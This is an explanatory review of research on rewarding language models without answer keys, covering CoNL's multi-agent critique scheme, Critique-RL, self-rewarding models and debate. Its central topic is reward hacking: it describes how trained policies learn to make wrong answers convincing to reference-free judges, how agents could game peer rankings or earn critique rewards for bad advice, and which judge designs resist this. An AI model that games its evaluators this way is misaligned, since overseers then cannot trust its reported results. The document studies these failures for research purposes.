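An answer key makes it easy to reward a model for good judgement. Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, propose a substitute that needs no key. They treat a critique as useful if the group rates the criticised solution more highly after its author has revised it. Their method, CoNL, uses four copies of one model with different personas, such as a rigorous formalist and an adversarial sceptic. A conversation has four rounds:

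1. Each agent solves the problem alone.
2. Each agent reads all the solutions and ranks them in pairs, for example by putting Agent 2 above Agent 0. It can't see the other agents' rankings. It also writes critiques of whichever agents it chooses.
3. Each agent reads the critiques of its own solution, together with everyone's original solutions, and either revises its work or defends it.
4. Each agent ranks the revised solutions in pairs.

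The rankings may contradict each other, so CoNL combines them with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into scores. It looks for the scores V that best fit all the comparisons, assuming that the chance of solution a beating solution b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a} + e^{V_b}}$$

The rankings from the second round give each agent k an initial score, and those from the fourth round give it a final score. If Tᵢ is the set of agents that agent i criticised, its rewards are

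$$r_{\text{sol}}(i) = V_i^{\text{final}}, \qquad r_{\text{diag}}(i) = \sum_{k \in T_i} \max\big(0,\ V_k^{\text{final}} - V_k^{\text{init}}\big)$$

$$r_{\text{meta}}(i) = \text{share of } i\text{'s final pairwise rankings that match the majority's}$$

The diagnostic reward, r_diag, has a weight of 2, and the other two rewards each have a weight of 1. The reward r_sol applies only to the original and revised solutions, r_diag only to the critiques, and r_meta only to the final rankings.

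The initial rankings receive no reward. If they shared in the diagnostic reward, an agent could increase its reward by ranking everyone low at first, so that their scores would rise later and its critiques would look helpful. Masking the initial rankings removes this direct incentive.

### What CoNL achieved

The closest comparison is with multi-agent self-rewarding, which uses the same four-round conversation but rewards an agent when its final answer matches the majority's. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

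| Benchmark | Untrained, one answer (%) | Untrained debate (%) | Self-rewarding (%) | CoNL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.0 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepMath (hard mathematics) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| FrontierScience | 43.0 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| USACO (programming) | 10.2 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 |

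CoNL also did better in 16 of 18 comparisons on three other models, usually by two to five points. The lead on AIME 2024 is only two of 30 problems, but Sui and Hooi averaged three runs and the pattern is consistent. These results are good evidence that their rewards work better than a plain vote on final answers.

The improvement over the untrained model is harder to interpret. CoNL's score is the accuracy of the solution that four agents ranked highest at the end of their conversation. Sui and Hooi report no score for a trained agent working alone, so it isn't clear how much the model itself improved. The training set also included problems from the benchmarks, without their answers, as in TTRL. Self-rewarding had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but the results don't show how well CoNL works on new problems.

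Sui and Hooi also state that CoNL closely matches reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their evidence is one training curve on DeepMath, and the main results include no model trained with an answer key. The chart runs to 100 steps, although its caption mentions 10,000. If the chart is right, the run was too short to rule out the kind of collapse that majority voting produced after several hundred steps.

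Removing parts of the method shows which ones matter. In the table below, ranking quality is the correlation between the agents' final scores and the correctness of their solutions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Version | DeepMath accuracy (%) | DeepMath ranking quality | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoNL | 87.1 | 0.78 | 73.5 | 0.65 |
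| No reward for critiques | 83.5 | 0.55 | 68.2 | 0.44 |
| No reward for matching the majority | 85.2 | 0.68 | 70.5 | 0.56 |
| No reward for solutions | 84.8 | 0.70 | 69.8 | 0.58 |
| No blind initial ranking | 82.5 | 0.45 | 67.5 | 0.39 |

The critique reward clearly helps, especially with ranking. But without it, CoNL still beats self-rewarding by 4.7 points on DeepMath, so more than half of its lead there comes from something else. On AIME 2025, CoNL without the critique reward scores two points below self-rewarding.

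Surprisingly, accuracy on DeepMath falls by only 2.3 points when training rewards neither the original nor the revised solution. Perhaps learning to criticise also makes the model better at solving, since both tasks use the same weights. Much of the score may instead come from critique and selection at test time.

Removing the blind initial ranking did the most damage. Sui and Hooi describe this change in one place as letting agents game the rankings and in another as removing the initial baseline, so it's hard to say which safeguard was responsible.

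They also counted how often the conversation changed an answer from wrong to right or the reverse. On DeepMath, it corrected 82.4% of the solutions that were wrong at first and made 3.1% of those that were right wrong. On AIME 2025, the rates were 41.2% and 9.4%. The critiques may not have caused all of these corrections, because each agent also saw its peers' original solutions before revising, and a wrong agent could have copied a right one. Showing agents the solutions without the critiques would separate the two effects.

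The DeepMath rates also don't fit the accuracy figures. If a share a of the initial solutions is right, the share that is right after revision should be

$$0.969a + 0.824(1 - a)$$

The untrained model gets 70.5% of the problems right on its own, which the correction rates would raise to 92.6% after revision. But only 89.5% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the four final solutions, and average accuracy can't be higher than that. The correction rates may come from a harder selection of problems. The AIME 2025 figures don't conflict in this way.

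### How a bad critique can earn a reward

CoNL's scores are relative, so they show which solutions the group prefers but not whether the solutions as a whole got better. Suppose four agents rank two solutions, P and Q, and split two against two, so both solutions score 0 on a scale centred on zero. Q's author then follows bad advice and breaks a sound proof, while P stays the same. Three of the four agents now prefer P, so the gap between the scores becomes ln 3, or about 1.10, and P's score rises to 0.55. Any agent that criticised P earns a reward, even though its critique changed nothing and even if it also gave Q's author the bad advice.

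If both authors fix a fatal error after good critiques, the agents are still evenly split, so both scores remain at 0 and neither critic earns a reward. CoNL uses a scale from 0 to 1, but changing the scale doesn't add the missing information about absolute quality.

Another weakness of the diagnostic reward is that every agent that criticised a solution gets the same amount when the solution's score rises, whether the agent's advice was useful, irrelevant or wrong. Since the reward for each target can't fall below zero, an agent never earns less by criticising every agent than by criticising a few.

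Rewarding agreement with the majority brings the main weakness of voting back into the judging. On the earlier price question, suppose three agents answer "unchanged" and one gives the correct answer, "4% lower". The fourth switches to "unchanged" after the other three object that the two changes cancel out. Its score rises because the agents now rate its solution as highly as the others, so its critics earn the diagnostic reward. All four agents also agree in their final rankings, so every part of the reward encourages the group to drop the only correct answer.

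Sui and Hooi respond to the charge of circularity in an appendix, arguing that the starting models can already recognise obvious errors, so the group's preferences are related to quality from the beginning. An author who receives a false critique can defend the original solution, and the other agents will see the defence. The score should then stay about the same, and the critic should earn nothing.

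This argument is reasonable for questions the group usually judges well. These may outnumber the questions that the majority answers correctly, because recognising a good solution can be easier than finding one. But the defence works only if the other agents can tell that it is right, and on the price question they can't, because they share the misconception.

Two of the paper's own worked examples illustrate the problem. In one, the task is to find the maximum of x² + y² for real numbers satisfying log₂(2x + y) = log₄(4xy). Rewriting and squaring the equation gives 4x² + y² = 0, which is impossible here because the logarithms need positive values. The critic reaches this equation, dismisses it as a slip and continues. The author changes its answer to 5, its score rises from 0.43 to 0.71, and the critic earns a reward of 1.40. Sui and Hooi give 5 as the correct answer, but the problem has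 no solution. (They also calculate the reward with a weight of 5, not the 2 they describe elsewhere.)

In the other example, the problem is to find the probability that a bug walking at random along the edges of a cube is back at its starting corner after exactly seven moves. The probability is zero, because a return always takes an even number of moves. One agent answers 91/729, and a critic questions its transition probabilities, which are wrong. The group sides with the agent that answered, and the critic gets no reward. Sui and Hooi present this as a false alarm that their method correctly ignored.

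In a third example, the final answer is right, but all four agents' scores rise together, and relative rankings can't show that every agent improved. The three examples show that a rising score is weak evidence of a correct critique, and that people who check the conversation can also miss the error. They don't show how often such mistakes happen, and the benchmark results suggest that the group is more often right than wrong.

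### What critics learn from an answer key

In *Critique-RL* (2026), Xi, Huang and colleagues studied a similar reward under much better conditions, because they could check revisions against an answer key. They trained a separate critic while keeping the model that solves the problems fixed. The critic reads a solution, judges whether it is correct and suggests changes, and the solver then tries again.

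They first rewarded the critic only for being helpful, in three different ways:

- It earned 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 otherwise.
- It earned the change in correctness, which is +1 for a wrong answer made right and −1 for a right answer made wrong.
- It earned 1 for a wrong answer made right, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. These rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critique can't affect, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more errors but also put more right answers at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

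A critic can be helpful without judging well. If two-thirds of the original answers are right, a critic that approves every answer and leaves them all unchanged earns the first reward two-thirds of the time. A critic that urges changes to all of them will sometimes get a wrong answer corrected by luck.

The remedy was to train judgement directly. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward when its verdict on the original answer agrees with the answer key. In the second, it is rewarded mainly for correct revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. The results on MATH for Qwen2.5-7B were:

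| Critic | Accuracy after revision (%) | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7 | – |
| Trained by imitation only | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| Then rewarded for helpfulness (the earlier method CTRL) | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Then rewarded for judgement and helpfulness | 58.4 | 85.2 |

Better judgement also seems to improve a critic's advice. Xi and colleagues used the answer key at test time to decide which answers needed revising, so the critic's verdicts no longer mattered. Their critic still led to more accurate revisions than the other critics did.

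CoNL's diagnostic reward also rewards helpfulness, but uses peer rankings instead of an answer key. The Critique-RL results suggest that such a reward shouldn't be enough to produce good judges. But in CoNL's ablations, rewarding critiques raised ranking quality on DeepMath from 0.55 to 0.78. The two results may differ because of CoNL's shared weights or its separate reward for rankings. Sui and Hooi don't report ranking quality for the untrained model, however, so we can't tell how much of the 0.78 came from training. Testing the same agents on a fixed set of right and wrong solutions, before and after training, would settle this.

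Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained judgement with an answer key, but within a single model. Their method, Self-Debate RL, samples eight solutions to a question and picks two. In the best version, these are one example each of the two most common answers. The model reads both solutions and answers the question again. Since the two solutions disagree, it has to work out which one to trust, if either. The key determines the reward for both the original and the new answers.

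They compared this with ordinary RLVR on the same mathematics questions, using five agents and one round of discussion. The averages over four benchmarks were:

| Model | RLVR, vote before discussion (%) | RLVR, vote after (%) | Self-Debate, vote before (%) | Self-Debate, vote after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
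| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion did almost nothing for the ordinary models, much as Choi and colleagues would predict, but after self-debate training it raised scores by as much as 4.9 points. Qwen3-8B-Base also improved when answering alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%. Some of that improvement may come from extra training data, since self-debate produces up to twice as many responses per question. The gain from discussion is harder to explain by extra data, and is the best evidence here that models can learn to make good use of each other's reasoning.

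### Who marks the answers in other systems

Several other methods have models read or grade one another, but they differ in how they determine which answers are right. *Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) uses an answer key. Two models take turns as drafter and challenger. The challenger reads a summary of the drafter's solution, with the final answer removed, and then solves the problem itself. It earns a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 2 for a right answer, and 3 for a right answer when the draft was wrong, plus a small reward for formatting.

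Beliaev describes this as rivals implicitly grading each other's reasoning. The rival provides material to learn from but never decides the reward. On 300 hard mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30%, or 35% when it could revise its own answer. The two-model system scored 46% without the extra point for beating the draft and 61% with it. These differences are large, but each comes from a single training run. Beliaev also tried both orders of the two models on the test problems and reported the better result. Beliaev acknowledges that the extra point may work by giving more weight to problems where the draft was unhelpful, rather than through competition.

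*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou et al., 2025) uses no answer key in training. Separate random draws pick one agent to propose a solution, one to look for faults and one to give a score τ of 1, 2 or 3. The solver earns (τ − 1)/2 and the critic earns the remainder, so their rewards add up to 1. The scorer decides who is right, but its own reward depends only on giving a readable score. It therefore has no incentive to favour either side or to become more accurate.

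Splitting the reward this way creates another problem, because the critic gets no reward when a solution scores 3, meaning it is correct. A critic that honestly finds no fault in a correct solution therefore does no better than one that invents a fault and fails to convince the scorer. Xue and colleagues report gains over untrained agents of up to 2.2 points for single answers and up to 19.8 points when agents work together in AutoGen. Their training data, unlike CoNL's, didn't overlap with the test benchmarks.

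*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in removing outside checks. One model writes the questions, answers them and judges the answers. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 using written criteria but no reference answer. Half of the solver's reward comes from this score and half from correct formatting. As in SAGE, the question-writer earns more when the solver does badly, and the judge is rewarded only for formatting. Unlike SAGE, *Multi-Agent Evolve* has no verifier, so only the judge assesses the answers.

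Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54% over the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the model's existing judgement was evidently good enough to produce some progress. But the judge's mistakes can distort the difficulty reward, as wrong reference answers could in SAGE, and the judge's own reward does not correct them.

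## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge that has no reference answer?

Multi-Agent Evolve based part of its solver's reward on scores from a judge that had no reference answers. Such a judge can score almost any task, so it is the obvious substitute where no answer key exists. But a policy can raise its scores either by getting more answers right or by making wrong answers look right. In most of the experiments that checked answers against a key, acceptance rates rose far more than accuracy.

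### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B to judge its own responses. They started with 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging derived from human rankings. In each later round, the model writes four responses to a new instruction and scores each from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses, then makes the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The updated model judges the responses in the next round.

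After two such rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's in 20.4% of comparisons, up from 9.9%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings of response pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. This was encouraging because a judge that improves along with the policy might keep supplying useful rewards.

But the average response also more than doubled in length, and raters tend to score longer responses higher. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could happen in their method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that methods of this kind do poorly in mathematics.

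### How a wrong answer gets through

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of an error that a judge with no reference answer can miss. In a word problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

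Suppose a solution is right except for its last sum, so it reads like a correct one. A judge that doesn't redo the addition can only rate how plausible the solution looks. Training a model on that judge's verdicts then leads it to make more of the kinds of mistakes the judge tends to miss.

### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect by keeping an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw. Qwen3-4B played both roles. Each round of training worked like this:

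1. The model answers each of 128 GSM8K training questions four times.
2. Acting as judge, it reads each answer with the accompanying reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. DPO trains the model on pairs made up of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question.

A program then compared the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the hidden key. The judge's instructions already asked it to grade strictly and to solve the problem itself when it had no key. Zhou also required the model to answer in a rigid format that suppressed its reasoning. This kept its accuracy near 20%, far below what it can achieve, so the judge had many wrong answers to catch.

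Over three runs of two rounds each, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou also ran five rounds and tested the model on 128 questions after each one. Acceptance stayed near 90%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Since the policy and the judge share weights, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model judge the trained model's wrong answers. On the 128 questions, it accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were also shorter on average than before, so the model hadn't just learned to pad them.

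As a control, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer and changed nothing else. The judge's over-acceptance hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. This is strong evidence that training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But the small gain in accuracy suggests that this setup was evidently poor for teaching mathematics, even with correct rewards. The flat accuracy under the judge's rewards is therefore weaker evidence against using the judge than the rise in acceptance is.

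### What determines the size of the gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

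Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, so the gap was

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 \approx 0.51$$

In the mildest of the three runs, f was 0.906 and m was 0.035 after training. With the average accuracy of 0.202, these rates give a gap of about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735. The headline figure of 0.74 measures how much the judge overrated the trained model, but training added only about 0.23 of that. More than two-thirds of the gap existed before training.

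If a is the policy's current accuracy, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can accept at most 100% of the answers. Zhou presents this limit as a falsifiable prediction, but it is only falsifiable if a is the accuracy before training. The gap could then exceed 1 − a if training made the policy less accurate.

The limit explains why accurate models show small gaps. In a single training run on a variant of GSM8K, Zhou let the policy reason at length. The policy started at 83.6% accuracy and finished with a gap of only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy started at 89.3% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

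A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. In the run with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because there were so few wrong answers. A judge like this gives little guidance on the questions the model still gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

Zhou showed the same answers to larger Qwen models and to judges from two other model families to check whether the policy had only learned to exploit one model's quirks. The figures below come from the mildest run. The panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

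| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) | Right answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| Panel of three | 43.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including judges not used for training. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. It still accepted 55% of wrong answers, and its average over all three runs was 65%.

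Correlated errors explain only part of this failure. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The larger problem is that each judge was too lenient. Adding judges works well when each one catches most errors, but two of these three caught fewer than one in ten.

When Zhou trained a model using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. An answer earns this reward only if three different models accept it, and other models apparently tend to accept such answers too.

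Wang found much less transfer between judges. A Llama judge accepted very few of the wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge, and only some of those that fooled the larger Qwen judges. Perhaps weak judges have weaknesses that other models don't share, and a policy finds these first, while stronger judges mostly miss errors that other models also miss.

### Making the judge answer first

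Zhou then changed the order of the judge's work while keeping the policy's answer in view. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still had a false-positive rate of 71.9%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only a match. On this set of 128 questions, that means it accepted only about one wrong answer, but the result held on the full test set when the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. There it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

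This remedy turns judging into an agreement test. The judge's opinion of the solution no longer matters, only whether two answers match. A wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so if the judge works independently and solves a share s of the questions that the policy got wrong, then

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, so if it solved them independently when judging, its false-positive rate would be at most 7%. Under the recompute instruction, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit. The judge therefore can't have been solving the problems independently, and the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict. When the judge committed to its own answer first, the rate was well below 7% because two models that are both wrong often give different answers.

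The reward is now much like the one in Co-RL, where two models label answers for each other, and it fails the same way when the models share a misconception. The judge must therefore be able to solve the problem and make different errors from the policy.

Zhou's experiment met both conditions unusually well. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, in effect a copy of the judge with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. A policy that already reasons as well as it can has no such advantage when it judges itself, and it is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

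When the blind-solving judge supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three short runs. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed essentially flat.

In programming, whether it helps to make a judge commit to its own solution first depends on the judge's ability. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, reasoning normally, and let a judge choose among them. When the same model was the judge, the gap between its acceptance of the chosen programs and their success on unit tests was 0.59. Committing first widened the gap to 0.64, because the model's own solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

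*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same pattern with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round, and the two highest-scoring programs were the starting points for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged intervals that do neither, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge found the line responsible and correctly described what it did, but gave the program full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own program first, that number fell to zero in both runs, because the judge's program was correct.

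On a second task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own program was wrong. Committing first increased the number of highly rated failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty program.

Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions. This takes little work, and in these experiments it predicted the judge's reliability better than model size did. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. Gozel discloses a competing interest, a new company that assesses automated evaluators, and the experiments cover only four small tasks. Still, the results are what one would expect if a judge that commits to its own answer first is then testing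 whether other answers agree with it.

### Does the result hold in other settings?

Zhou's main experiment is narrow, with two rounds of training on school mathematics and a policy that couldn't reason properly. The programming results show that a large gap can occur even when reasoning isn't suppressed, but they involved selection without training.

In a repeat of the training with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. Whether a policy learns to exploit the judge's weakness in such a short time seems to be partly luck. In the three runs where acceptance rose, about 40% of answers were cut off at the length limit, compared with 14% before training, so the Gemma policy may have changed differently from the Qwen policy, whose convincing errors got shorter.

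Wang provides the best independent test. It used GRPO instead of DPO, ran for 150 to 250 steps and kept the judges' weights fixed. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that had first learned from 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions and could write out their reasoning. The reward was based on the judge's probability of saying that the answer was correct. To measure acceptance, Wang used a threshold at which each judge had initially accepted 80% of the right answers. The smaller policy began at 33% accuracy and ended as follows:

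| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 (%) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 | 89 | 21 |

No combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Training with the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge probably explains that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the key, which could be chance. Its accuracy stayed near its starting level with the key, whereas training with the weaker judges severely reduced its accuracy.

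These results also contradict Zhou's assumption that training leaves accuracy unchanged. With the OLMo-2-1B judge, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge accepted practically everything, leaving a gap of about 0.98 between acceptance rate and accuracy. Zhou's rule would have limited that gap to 0.67.

Larger judges were harder to fool within each model family, but size was a poor guide to how easily judges from different families were fooled, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Wang's judges all had to answer yes or no immediately, without calculating first, while Zhou's ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might do considerably better, but neither experiment tests that properly.

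Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, found that self-judging can help under some conditions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe responses and used GPT-5 as the standard of correctness. At first, the model's verdicts on its own responses matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of training raised the quality of its responses, as judged by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then deliberately made some of the model's verdicts wrong. When this lowered initial agreement to 80.6%, quality rose by only 0.3 points, and when it lowered agreement to 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points. The level of agreement below which training reduced quality was different for a smaller Llama model, so no single level is safe for all models.

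They also separated the harm done by wrong verdicts from that done by updating the judge along with the policy. In some runs that started from 72.1% agreement, they froze the judge after the first update. Quality then fell by only another 0.1 points, compared with 12.8 when the judge kept changing with the policy. Freezing the judge isn't enough in general, since Wang's judges were frozen and still failed. It probably worked here because the added errors were random, which gave the policy no consistent weakness to exploit.

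### When models check answers well

Model judges tend to accept wrong responses even when no model is being trained to satisfy them. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. Some judges also accept responses that contain no solution. When the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. Exceptions include a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

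Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for the conditions in which checking is useful. They had 37 models solve and check problems from nine benchmarks, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the improvement from sampling answers until the verifier accepts one:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{solver's accuracy}$$

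According to Zhou's figures, about 28% of the answers that Qwen3-4B accepted before training were correct, 7 points above the policy's accuracy. After training, the difference was only about 1 point, although the judge still accepted almost every correct answer. With blind solving, about 96% of the accepted answers would be correct.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families. The more closely a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their family. This is a serious problem for self-rewarding, because a model that judges its own answers can be expected to accept its mistakes more readily as it improves.

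Part of the reason may be that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain are ones the same model has already missed once.

These results favor using a judge from another model family, but they come from selecting answers, not from training. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the final gap was still large at 0.40, though smaller than the 0.61 gap when the policy judged itself on the same number of test questions. Some of that difference may exist because the Llama judge was stricter from the start.

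Lu and colleagues also measured larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual or specialist knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling one in, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it, so a judge that doesn't know the fact is little help. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that problem difficulty mainly affects whether verifiers recognise right answers, while the answering model's ability affects how well verifiers detect wrong ones.

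Judging is much easier with a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither a reference nor relevant background knowledge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645, where 0.5 is chance level. Background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and a reference answer alone raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it, which is also why answer keys work so well.

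### When the judge rejects right answers

Making a judge stricter reduces false positives but also makes it reject more right answers, and the policy learns from those rejections too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models never learned to abstain, so the researchers raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

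Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten them. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not show that it had stopped answering almost all questions in one category.

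To show that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance changed them by hand. In a version that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem. At the strict setting, the two models trained with it lost 85% and 95% of the category because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

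False acceptances spread much less in these experiments than in Zhou's runs, where convincing errors appeared on new questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer here, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. This may be because Zhou's policy wrote out some reasoning, which it could learn to make more persuasive in general, while these answers were only a few words long. Yue and Vance did find that a judge's preference for a form of answer, such as a longer one, carried over to new questions.

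Yue and Vance also tested a label-free reward that used no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and stored the majority answer as the label if at least 20 agreed. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100, and they refused to answer on only about one in ten of the former capitals they had known. On one dataset, Qwen was so overconfident that the threshold had to be 27 instead of 20, and the researchers needed questions with known answers to find that out. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge that also saw no reference answers, scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes, and they kept naming the former capitals.

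## Does an opposing debater keep the judge accurate?

When a judge works alone, the policy learns to produce answers whose flaws the judge misses. Debate adds an opposing model that earns a reward when the judge rejects the answer, which gives it a reason to point out those flaws. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, a weak judge stayed useful for much longer with debate than alone. But the opponent also learned to exploit the judge, and the method worked only after the researchers limited how much the opponent could write.

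### Why a lie should be easier to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them debate in front of a human judge. Two debaters receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge picks the winner, and training makes each debater better at winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, the model answers questions without a debate.

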